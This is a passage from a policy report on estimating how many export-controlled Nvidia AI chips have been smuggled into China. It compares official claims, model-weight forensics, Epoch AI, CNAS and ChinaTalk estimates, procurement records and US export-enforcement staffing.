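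Outsiders have the same difficulty with individual sightings. *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Bloomberg's reporters traced one rack of GB300s, a version of Nvidia's B300 hardware, from the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte to a Chinese data centre linked to Alice Huang. The reporters established who was involved and where the rack went without any secret access. But a full rack holds 72 chips, or around 180 H100e, and tracing one doesn't show how many others followed the same route.

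The large public figures come from records of sales and trade. A House committee said in November 2026 that the US had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), though deliveries may have been much lower. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, a newsletter from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, used trade statistics and private industry sources to estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China without approval. At the rates in the table, 1.5 gigawatts would be 1 million H100e if all the chips were H100s and 1.9 million if all were B200s.

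Intelligence agencies can combine the trade statistics that outside analysts use with licence files and secret reports, so their estimate of a country's total AI computing stock may be better than any outside estimate. But most of the improvement could come from the licence files, which agencies could then correct using intelligence, for example by showing that a Malaysian buyer was a front.

After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress in December 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote that the scale of chips reaching China "remains unknown". EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* reports that Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the council, wants investigators to establish how many chips Nvidia and its customers supplied to each data centre, and the Commerce Department to share licensing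 records with Congress every quarter. Both proposals rely on company and government records and require no spying.

### The claim about DeepSeek's H100s

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, chips that Nvidia has needed a licence to sell to China since 2022. The official also said that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls, and was trying to reach American chips remotely through data centres there.

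The official's wording is vague. "Access" could mean ownership or rental, and "large volumes" could mean 2,000 chips or 50,000. The official said DeepSeek "sought" to use shell companies, but declined to say whether it had succeeded or to give further details about them. A reader could conclude that at least one senior official believed DeepSeek could use many H100s, but the statement contains no figure that an analyst could use in an estimate of China's stock.

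The only number in the interview came from written records. The official alleged that DeepSeek was helping Chinese military and intelligence operations, and said that procurement documents of the Chinese military and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times. Reuters could not independently verify the documents.

DeepSeek did not answer questions about its chips or the alleged shell companies, and the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries did not respond. Nvidia said it does not support parties that have violated US export controls, and that the controls had effectively shut it out of China's data-centre market. The second claim covered Nvidia's own sales, not any chips DeepSeek may have obtained through others.

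### The claim about Blackwell chips

US rules bar the export to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that smugglers had brought Blackwells to DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the site's unnamed sources said companies installed the chips in data centres in countries that could buy them, waited for inspectors from server equipment makers to leave, then dismantled the machines and shipped them to China. Nvidia rejected the report, according to Torre News' *Nvidia refutes report that China's DeepSeek is using its banned Blackwell* (2025).

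Two months later a senior Trump administration official made a similar claim to Reuters, in a report that Arab News published. The official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, that the chips were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia, in northern China, and that DeepSeek would remove the technical signs of their use. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips.

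This time Nvidia declined to comment. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "expansive use of export controls" without confirming or denying the claim.

Readers in February could not tell whether the official had separate evidence. An intercept or a satellite picture would have made the claim much stronger than The Information's report alone. If the government had relied on the same smugglers as the journalists, the official's claim added no new evidence. The timing also calls for some caution, because the administration was deciding whether to let DeepSeek buy H200s and officials disagreed about chip sales to China. Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, treated the claim as established and argued that it showed how short China was of its own chips.

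Public evidence on part of the claim came later. DeepSeek released the model, DeepSeek-V4, in April 2026 and made public its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In November, Will DePue published a technical analysis of the weights, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

DePue's method uses the random numbers that developers fill a model with before training. A chip divides the work of generating these numbers among its processor cores, so their arrangement depends on how many cores the chip has. A B200 or B300 has 148, and the versions in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems have 152. Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the starting values. DePue recovered these traces and searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of starting seed and arrangement for one that reproduced them.

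Both versions of DeepSeek-V4 matched Blackwell. Sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. With so many combinations, chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 sigma, but the strongest evidence for each of the six Chinese models that DePue linked to Blackwell was at least 49 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For the smaller V4 model, DePue reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips and ruled out specially configured AMD hardware, the only alternative identified in the analysis.

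This is strong evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells to create the starting values. DeepSeek probably also trained the model on them, since a developer has little reason to start a model on one type of chip and train it on another. But the analysis cannot show where the chips were. The result is consistent with both a smuggled cluster in Inner Mongolia, which would add to China's compute stock, and a lawful rental in Malaysia, which would not.

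The method cannot test the earlier claim about H100s either, because H100s and H800s leave the same traces. DeepSeek disclosed that it had trained its previous main model, DeepSeek-V3, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

Even if everything the official said in February is true, it adds little to a national count. DePue's best estimate is that training the larger V4 model took 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a range of 750 to 6,000. At 2.5 H100e each, the best estimate equals 5,000 to 6,250 H100e, about 2% of the low end of Epoch AI's interval for chips smuggled into China through 2025.

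The part of the claim that outsiders could check held up, so readers could reasonably give the next anonymous claim of this kind somewhat more credit. But this is only one success, and officials choose which findings to disclose. Reuters would normally know who its source is and whether that person is in a position to know. It may not know whether the agencies agree or how confident they are, and an unnamed official is hard to hold to account if the claim is wrong.

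### What the agencies publish about quantity

The pages on AI in the U.S. Intelligence Community's latest *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) contain no figure for China's chips or computing capacity. Elsewhere, the report estimates that more than 3,000 missiles can threaten the United States today and that more than 16,000 will by 2035. It also estimates that al-Qaeda has 15,000 to 28,000 members and that Russia's Arctic fleet has 42 icebreakers.

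Those pages describe advanced chips as the basis of the most advanced AI research, and China as the most capable competitor, which aims to overtake the US by 2030. They list China's strengths as talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships, but not computing power. The omission may reflect a view that computing power is China's weak point, but the agencies don't say so. When Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, presented the assessment to the Senate in March, she repeated the judgement about China as a competitor and gave no figure for computing capacity either (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

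In the 2025 edition, the agencies made a similar judgement about ambition, writing that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030, as Dawn reported. No outside estimator appears to use a chip count from that edition, which suggests it did not contain one. The best-known official figure on Chinese production, the Commerce Department's estimate of Huawei's chip output, came from testimony to Congress.

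The agencies have published an estimate of al-Qaeda's membership, which is also hard to count, so difficulty alone doesn't explain why they haven't published one for smuggled chips. The top of their al-Qaeda range is almost twice the bottom. A range for smuggled chips might be much wider, since the top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom. The agencies may fear exposing a source, or may not have made an estimate they trust. Publishing a figure would also be politically awkward while the administration is approving chip sales to China. The 2026 assessment offers policymakers more information in a classified setting, so a classified estimate could exist.

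No public law seems to require U.S. intelligence agencies to produce or publish an estimate of China's AI computing capacity, although Congress also gives them instructions in classified annexes that outsiders can't read. Both editions of ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, including the 2025 one, respond to Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2021, which requires a yearly report on worldwide threats in general. By contrast, the Pentagon has a regular occasion to publish estimates of China's nuclear warheads, because Congress requires it to report on China's military every year. It has used those reports to publish rounded warhead estimates.

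## How do outside analysts estimate what they cannot see?

Outside groups that publish figures for China's compute stock can use company filings to estimate lawful imports and Chinese-made chips. Smugglers don't publish filings, so these groups have to estimate the number of smuggled chips by extrapolating from cases reported in court papers and the press.

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of all AI compute in China at the time under the median estimate, and the majority at the top of the interval.

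Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling into China and combined them. One starts with chips that left lawful supply chains outside China, and the other with the dealers who sell banned chips inside the country. The two estimates should roughly agree, because nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages.

### Adding up the alleged diversions

The first estimate begins with twelve cases from 2024 and 2025 that prosecutors or journalists have described. Together they cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest involves a student with six chips. Two cases make up almost 90% of the H100e total: the Supermicro servers, at about 141,000 H100e, and the chips that seemed to be missing from Megaspeed's data centres, at about 111,000. Epoch AI left out attempts known to have failed.

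To allow for chips that never reached China, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware got there. The Megaspeed evidence comes from press reports, which are weaker evidence than an indictment, so Epoch AI uses a wider range for that case, from none of the missing chips to all 50,000. It also reduces the alleged amount by a median of about 20% to allow for inaccurate reporting in general.

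The last step is to divide by the detection rate, for which the median assumption is 25%. With the midpoint of each range, the calculation looks like this:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro, three-quarters of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed, half of 111,000 | 55,000 |
| The ten other cases | 30,000 |
| Sum | 191,000 |
| After the 80% discount | 153,000 |
| Divided by a 25% detection rate | about 610,000 |

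Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation instead of using midpoints. The simulation repeats the calculation many times, each time picking every uncertain input at random from its range. The median result is about 530,000 H100e, somewhat below the midpoint estimate, and the 90% interval is 180,000 to 1.6 million.

### The detection rate

The detection rate affects the answer more than any other correction. Suppose investigators have confirmed 150,000 smuggled H100e, close to the discounted figure in the table.

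| Assumed detection rate | Implied total, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | about 190,000 |

A change in the rate affects the total most when the rate is low. Raising the rate from 10% to 15% lowers the total by 500,000 H100e, while raising it from 75% to 80% lowers it by only 12,500.

No one has measured this detection rate for AI chips, so Epoch AI used research on other offences, citing rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can also uncover that offender's earlier deals. For example, an agent who obtains a server dealer's invoices may find two years of sales rather than the single shipment found in a drug seizure.

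That is a fair argument for a rate above the one for drugs, but chips may be harder to detect than tax evasion. Tax evaders usually live in the country whose officials are looking for them. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal inside China, so the Chinese police have no reason to look, and American agents can't easily look there. The tax figure is also based on better evidence, because a tax authority can thoroughly audit a random sample of returns and work out how much its ordinary audits miss. Nobody has published anything similar for Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia.

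The estimate also depends on whether the detection rate counts schemes or chips. If one scheme has 100,000 chips, nine others have 5,000 each, and investigators find only the largest, they have detected 10% of the schemes but 69% of the chips. If large schemes are easier to notice, a rate from studies that count offenders will be too low for chips, and the estimated total will be too high.

Epoch AI's report gives two different ranges for its assumption. The main text has a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote has 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The choice of range barely changes the median or high end of the estimate, but it does change the low end. With 150,000 confirmed H100e, the implied total would be 250,000 at a rate of 60% and about 190,000 at 80%.

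New smuggling cases can also distort the estimate. Suppose prosecutors announce tomorrow that a company smuggled 50,000 H100e into China in 2025. The true total hasn't changed, because those chips were already there, but an analyst who still assumes a 25% detection rate will add 200,000 to the estimate. The analyst should also raise the detection rate, since investigators have now found a larger share of the total, but nobody knows how much to raise it.

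### Counting the dealers

The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI took most of the inputs for 2024 from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published in 2025.

In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were advertising banned Nvidia chips online, and its reporters spoke to 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist searched Chinese marketplaces and found a similar number of advertisers. Some of these sellers may have had no chips or run several shops, and other dealers don't advertise. CNAS therefore assumed that the true number could be half or double that, and used a 90% interval of 38 to 150 dealers. It also assumed that the average dealer sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or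 204 to 12,000 a year.

The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips per dealer a year, which multiply to 117,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then adds the chips that buyers import without a dealer. It assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the trade, which raises the total in this example to 143,000.

The weakest input is the number of chips each dealer sells a year. The news reports that CNAS collected imply an average of about 200, the bottom of the range in its model. At that rate, 75 dealers would sell 15,000 chips a year, roughly a tenth of CNAS's median. Grunewald and Fist assumed a higher average because reporters had found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers are the least likely to talk to a journalist. They also acknowledge that reporters notice large orders more readily than small ones, which suggests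 that a typical dealer sells less than the reports imply. Cases that have emerged since make large hidden dealers more plausible, but most of the estimate still consists of sales that no one has reported.

For 2025, Epoch AI had less evidence because fewer journalists were counting dealers, so it widened its range to between 20 and 200 dealers. It also allowed for much larger dealers from April to July, when the US government restricted exports of the H20 to China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in China during those months, almost $400 million of it through one company, Gate of the Era.

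The simulation also needs a rule for how dealers' sales vary together. Epoch AI combined a shock that affects the whole market with variation between dealers. Giving every dealer in a run the same sales would make the range unrealistically wide, because all of them could have a huge year at once. Varying each dealer's sales independently would make it too narrow, because good and bad years would cancel out. The simulation's median is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

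### How the two estimates become one

In each run of the simulation, Epoch AI takes one result from the diversion side and one from the dealer side and calculates a weighted average. It gives diversion more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the dealer side's 700,000 than to the diversion side's 530,000. Both sides have a long upper tail, and a very high result raises an average more than a very low one can lower it. For example, results of 200,000 and 1.8 million average a million with equal weights.

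Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range. The top of the interval is about nine times the bottom for diversion and ten times for the dealer side, but 5.5 times for the combined estimate. This narrowing is justified only if the two estimates have separate sources of error. Giving diversion a 60% weight and assuming fully independent errors reproduces the published median and interval almost exactly. If the errors always moved together, the same weights would give a median of about 600,000 and an interval of 200,000 to 1.9 million.

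The truth is probably somewhere in between. Five of the twelve cases appear on both sides, though they are small. Both also depend on an assumption about how many of the chips were B200s rather than H100s. Epoch AI says it can't tell how many of the chips in the Financial Times report were the same ones that prosecutors later described in the Supermicro case. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

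### Three estimates with shared inputs

CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of roughly 17,000 to 770,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria, adds a simulation for 2025 and estimates 452,000 H100e for the two years, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The table compares the medians, using Epoch AI's conversions where the other two didn't publish a number.

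| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 | 159,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | no estimate | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, both years | no estimate | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers carried. ChinaTalk counts the 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 as 140,000 H100e, reasoning that nobody would bother to smuggle an old model. In the CNAS model, about a third were A100s, which lowers the total to 103,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes more B200s than Zakaria does.

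All three medians for 2024 fall between 100,000 and 160,000 H100e, but this agreement provides little confirmation because the estimates share inputs. Zakaria's 2024 figure is the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI's dealer model uses the CNAS ranges for the number of dealers and their sales. If China had half as many dealers in 2024 as CNAS assumed, the CNAS median would fall by nearly half, ChinaTalk's total would fall by almost 70,000 H100e, and Epoch AI's dealer estimate for that year would halve. For 2025, both later estimates also use the Financial Times report and the Supermicro indictment.

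ChinaTalk in turn borrows from Epoch AI. It estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100e of computing power, of which about a million is rented abroad and so isn't part of the stock. Its figures for lawful Nvidia imports and Huawei's chips come largely from Epoch AI's data. Both sources conclude that China holds somewhat less than 2 million H100e, but they partly use the same numbers.

ChinaTalk attempted a separate check. Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much computing China needs to train its models and serve their users. He and Zakaria compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at roughly 2.8 million H100e. Their agreement is some reassurance about the total, although Corvino had to guess the largest item in his inference estimate, AI use by Chinese companies, which he put at about 40% of the American level. The agreement is a poor test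 of the smuggling figure, because smuggled chips make up only 16% of Zakaria's total and he could be wrong about them by a factor of two without creating a noticeable gap between the two totals.

Customs data offer a better test because they don't depend on dealers or prosecutors. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a separate Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compares the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, about $18,000, the missing $3.2 billion would buy around 180,000 H100e. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could legal shipments from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong, because customs services often credit imports to the country that made the goods. Some of the servers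 may also have contained chips that China was allowed to buy. Still, a gap this large on a single route is more consistent with hundreds of thousands of smuggled H100e than with tens of thousands.

### What Chinese procurement papers show

Other researchers look for the chips' buyers in procurement records. Chinese universities, ministries and military units publish many of their tenders and contracts, and some of these list the chip model.

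*Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (C4ADS, 2026), a study by a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined such papers with trade and company records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips often took up only a few lines of a much larger contract, and the sellers were often regional firms with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. A state telecommunications institute, for example, bought four A100s from a company that wasn't an authorised Nvidia distributor. The study also traced 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

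At $18,000 per H100e, those shipments come to about 750 H100e. Even with the 56 university chips added, that is little more than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents and covered only about six months of procurement. Analysts can use the findings to learn how chips travel and who buys them, but not to determine whether the total is 300,000 or 1.6 million.

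A purchase of a banned chip doesn't prove recent smuggling. By ChinaTalk's count, China lawfully bought nearly 200,000 A100s before October 2022, so a university that buys four of them in 2025 may be getting old stock. A tender is weaker evidence than a contract, because the buyer may never receive what it asks for. In one of the C4ADS examples, Shanghai Maritime University had requested two A800s and ten gaming cards but had not yet awarded the tender.

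The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied the Chinese military's requests for proposals, notices in which a unit describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) draws on a collection running into 2026 and reports hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware. In May 2025, for instance, a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared signatures. In July 2024, a unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to be able to provide V100s or A100s.

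Nvidia's chief executive has said that the Chinese military can't rely on American chips. The requests are good evidence that parts of the military want them anyway, though many other notices in the collection require Chinese technology. But McFaul and Bresnick say they can't assess the scale of military use from their documents.

In similar work at the data company WireScreen, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and mapped a supply network of 374 companies. Military units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Some of these requests date from years when it was still legal to sell those chips to China.

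Analysts can't use any of these counts as a detection rate because they don't know what share of Chinese buyers publish their purchases. Private companies such as DeepSeek don't have to publish theirs, and they probably hold far more chips than the universities.

### What outsiders do better

The main advantage of the public estimates is that anyone can check them. CNAS and ChinaTalk published their code, so a reader who thinks 150 dealers is too many can change the number and run the model again. Epoch AI describes the range for each of its main inputs. The mismatch between its text and its footnote is slightly embarrassing, but outsiders could find it only because Epoch published its assumptions. Only people with a clearance could notice the same mismatch in a classified estimate.

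Outside analysts also publish how uncertain they are, which the anonymous officials who spoke about DeepSeek's chips did not do.

Analysts also publish their corrections. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that its data on who owns the world's chips counted some of the American company Oracle's chips twice, because it had not subtracted them from another category. This inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026). Readers can question estimates in public as well. One reader of the ChinaTalk article asked whether its estimate should change in light of a Chinese government speech that, by the reader's account, put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). The answer depends on the type of operation, which the reader did not specify. The figure would equal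 about 800,000 H100e if it refers to 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if it refers to 16-bit ones.

Analysts' old forecasts also stay on the record, so readers can compare them with later estimates. In CNAS (2023), Fist and Grunewald guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. They also gave a 50% chance that a concerted effort would bring in more than 12,500 in 2024. Their 2025 estimate for 2024 was eleven times that number, because journalists had since found much larger deals. They may have been too low in 2023 or too high in 2025, and nobody can yet say which.

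Some outside work is less open. Nanos and colleagues explain their figure of 1.5 gigawatts in an article behind a paywall, so few people can test the figure.

People who quote an estimate also tend to leave out its published error range. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, wrote that "one estimate" put the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 at over 450,000, but gave no interval. The number could be ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e or Epoch AI's 466,000 chips, which are different quantities.

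### Where the cases come from

Outsiders have little chance of collecting their own detailed evidence inside China. Researchers could trace Western chips in Russian weapons because Ukrainian soldiers had collected the weapons, and CNAS points out that nobody in China can collect servers in the same way. Company records there are private, and people who help foreign researchers risk punishment.

The estimates therefore rely heavily on governments. Cases brought by American or Singaporean prosecutors account for about 160,000 of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's list. Megaspeed accounts for another 111,000, a figure that traces back to an audit Nvidia carried out at the US government's request, which became public through the press. Cases that journalists found by talking to dealers add up to around 9,000 H100e, or 3% of the total. Journalists' interviews matter much more on the dealer side,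 but even there the largest numbers are extrapolations.

A single announcement can therefore change an estimate substantially. Before the Supermicro indictment, ChinaTalk's simulation put the median for 2025 at 240,000 H100e. Zakaria then raised the lower bound to reflect the new case, which raised the median to 312,000. The stock in China had not changed, but the earlier figure was too low because the government had not yet told the public what it knew.

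The Megaspeed case could lower the estimates of diversion. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) notes that Nvidia has since said it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the missing chips, but hasn't said how many it found there. If none of those chips went to China, the midpoint calculation for diversion falls from about 610,000 to 435,000 H100e.

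Grunewald also cites a report by The Information that could raise the estimates. Two people who know Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, said she helped arrange shipments that moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of these were Megaspeed's. If all of them were new to Epoch AI's list, it would be a mistake to scale them up using a 25% detection rate, because a discovery that large would be strong evidence that investigators and reporters had already found much more than a quarter of the trade. With each chip counted as one H100e, that rate and the usual discount would add almost 770,000 H100e and more than double the diversion estimate.

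Weaker enforcement would distort the estimates in the opposite direction. If BIS lost half its agents next year, prosecutors would probably bring fewer cases, and an analyst who kept assuming a 25% detection rate would report that smuggling had declined. The analyst would have to lower the assumed rate whenever enforcement weakened, which requires knowing how many people are looking for smuggled chips and how much they can cover.

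## How far does enforcement staffing limit detection?

BIS has a few hundred people to enforce US export controls worldwide, on goods ranging from firearms to machine tools. Budget papers and audits give fairly reliable staff counts. The evidence on how many violations BIS misses for lack of staff is weaker, because most of it comes from BIS officials who were asking Congress for money.

### Where the new positions went

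The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 585 in fiscal year 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress. The bureau's funding roughly doubled over the same period, or rose by about half after adjusting for inflation.

More than half of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects American supply chains from foreign technology, such as Chinese software in cars. That office doesn't look for smuggled chips.

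| Part of BIS | Positions in 2013 | Positions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and rule-writing | 217 | 218 |
| Enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| Management, including the supply-chain office | 15 | 120 |
| Total | 403 | 585 |

Between 2013 and 2023 the number of licence applications that BIS processed each year rose by 53%, to almost 38,000, while its licensing staff barely grew. End-use checks rose by 46%, from 1,033 to 1,509, about as fast as the enforcement staff did.

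GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan. BIS's last plan, written in 2016, was meant to guide its budgets from 2018 to 2022, but its budget requests stopped mentioning the plan after 2017. By the time GAO asked about it, the employees who had worked on it had left. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model for an assessment in March 2024, but did not share the model, so outsiders can't check how many more agents BIS needs. Commerce, BIS's parent department, accepted GAO's recommendation to write a long-term plan.

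### Caseload per agent

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote in its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* that its agents handled an average of 26 cases and 19 leads each, though a later page gives 23 cases. According to BIS, agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations handle 6 to 10 cases.

Suppose an agent has 1,800 working hours a year after holidays and leave. An even split among 45 cases and leads gives each one 40 hours, or one working week, a year. If the agent spends only a day on each lead, about 63 hours remain for each case. An agent with eight cases and no leads would have 225 hours for each case.

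Agents don't divide their time evenly among their cases. Tracing servers through a chain of front companies could occupy one agent for a year while that agent's other cases wait. The average is also a poor measure of chip enforcement, because it covers everything BIS controls. Two agents who work on the same case may both count it, and some cases may be nearly dormant.

BIS, which had about 150 criminal investigators at the time, wrote that adding 193 agents would cut the average caseload to between 6 and 10 cases per agent. If the investigators had 23 cases each, or 3,450 in total, spreading those cases across 343 agents would bring the average to about 10. If they had 26 each, the new average would be about 11. Both results assume that the new agents don't open any cases of their own. If they did, the average would fall less, but BIS would detect more violations.

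Agents also depend on engineers, who have to establish that an item needed a licence before BIS can get a warrant or prosecutors can file charges. In 2025 BIS had 33 technical staff for this work, about one for every five investigators. In 2023 it made about 3,400 such determinations, or roughly 100 for each of the 33 staff it had in 2025.

### Officers abroad

BIS had 12 export control officers in mid-2025, in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. Of the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk in its November 2026 rule, only Singapore had a resident officer. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, asked Congress in June 2025 for enough money to have 30 officers, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

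By the summer of 2026 the number of officers was 25, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) and Kessler's prepared testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). Neither explains where the new officers are, or whether 25 counts people at work or funded posts.

In fiscal year 2024 BIS completed about 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries, an average of 24 per country across all controlled goods. If the 12 resident officers had done all of them, each would have done 120, or more than two a week. BIS also sends agents from the United States to countries without a resident officer, which takes the agents away from their cases.

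### How many visits it takes to find a diverter

Imagine 1,000 foreign companies that buy AI chips, ten of which divert them. Officials choose companies at random and always recognise a diverter when they visit one. Then:

chance of missing all ten = 990/1,000 × 989/999 × 988/998 × …, with one factor for each visit

Now suppose analysts first use the purchase records to pick out 100 suspicious buyers, such as companies founded last month that have ordered thousands of chips but have no electricity contract. Six of the ten diverters are among them. Officials visit all 100 before choosing at random from the rest.

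| Visits | Random: chance of finding at least one diverter | Random: average number found | Targeted: average number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 40% | 0.5 | 3 |
| 100 | 65% | 1 | 6 |
| 200 | 89% | 2 | 6.4 |

With 100 random visits, officials have a good chance of finding at least one diverter, but on average they find only one of the ten. Doubling the visits raises that to two, while choosing the original 100 well raises it to six. In this example, a few good analysts would therefore help more than doubling the number of officers abroad. But the first 100 targeted visits cover all the suspicious buyers, so the next 100 find less than half a diverter on average.

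All these numbers are too high if diverters can deceive the visitor. If half of them manage it, every average in the table halves.

Targeted checks are less useful for estimating China's compute stock. A high hit rate among suspicious buyers shows that the analysts chose well, but not how many diverters there are among the rest. Random visits could show that. If officials visited 300 of the 1,000 buyers at random and found three diverters, the best estimate would be 1% of all buyers, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2% to 3%. That range is wide, but nobody outside government now has any measured rate. A short-staffed bureau has an obvious reason not to make these visits, since they would take up about a fifth of the checks BIS makes in a year and nearly all of them would be to honest companies.

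### Turnover and slower licensing in 2025

Staff turnover at BIS reached nearly 20% in 2025. With 585 positions, BIS would have to replace up to 117 people in a year to stay the same size. It already had trouble filling posts, with 52 of those positions vacant at the end of fiscal year 2024.

The staff who left included technical specialists, who are especially hard to replace. A new engineer can fill the post quickly but may need years to learn which server configurations fall under which control, or which distributors in Singapore have a history of vague answers. The departures also affect agents, who need these specialists' help to obtain warrants and bring charges.

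Licensing also slowed, probably in part because of staff losses. But Sheppard Mullin cites reports that BIS put some licences on hold in 2025 and told licensing officers not to discuss cases informally with applicants. More staff would not have sped up applications that BIS's leadership had decided to hold.

Slow licensing can hurt detection as well as trade. A licensing officer is often the first official to see a new buyer's name, and an officer with a long queue has less time to ask why a small company in Johor wants 4,000 B200s. Exporters who can't get an answer from BIS may also decide for themselves that they don't need a licence and ship without leaving a licence file.

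### Is staff the binding limit?

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that BIS's enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He said the enforcement unit, which had 299 people, should be "orders of magnitude larger". Taken literally, that would mean at least 30,000 people, but his budget request was for 669.

Staffing is the binding limit if adding people would increase detection and improving anything else would not. This depends on where potential cases stall. The table shows how an investigation would handle 100 hypothetical buyers who divert hardware. In the first column, analysts can connect the records for half of the buyers who leave a trace, agents have time for 15 investigations, and foreign governments give enough help in two-thirds of those investigations.

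| | Now | Twice the agents | Four times the agents | Four times the agents, twice the analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting buyers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Leave a trace in records BIS can get | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Analysts connect the records | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Agents investigate | 15 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Foreign government helps enough | 10 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

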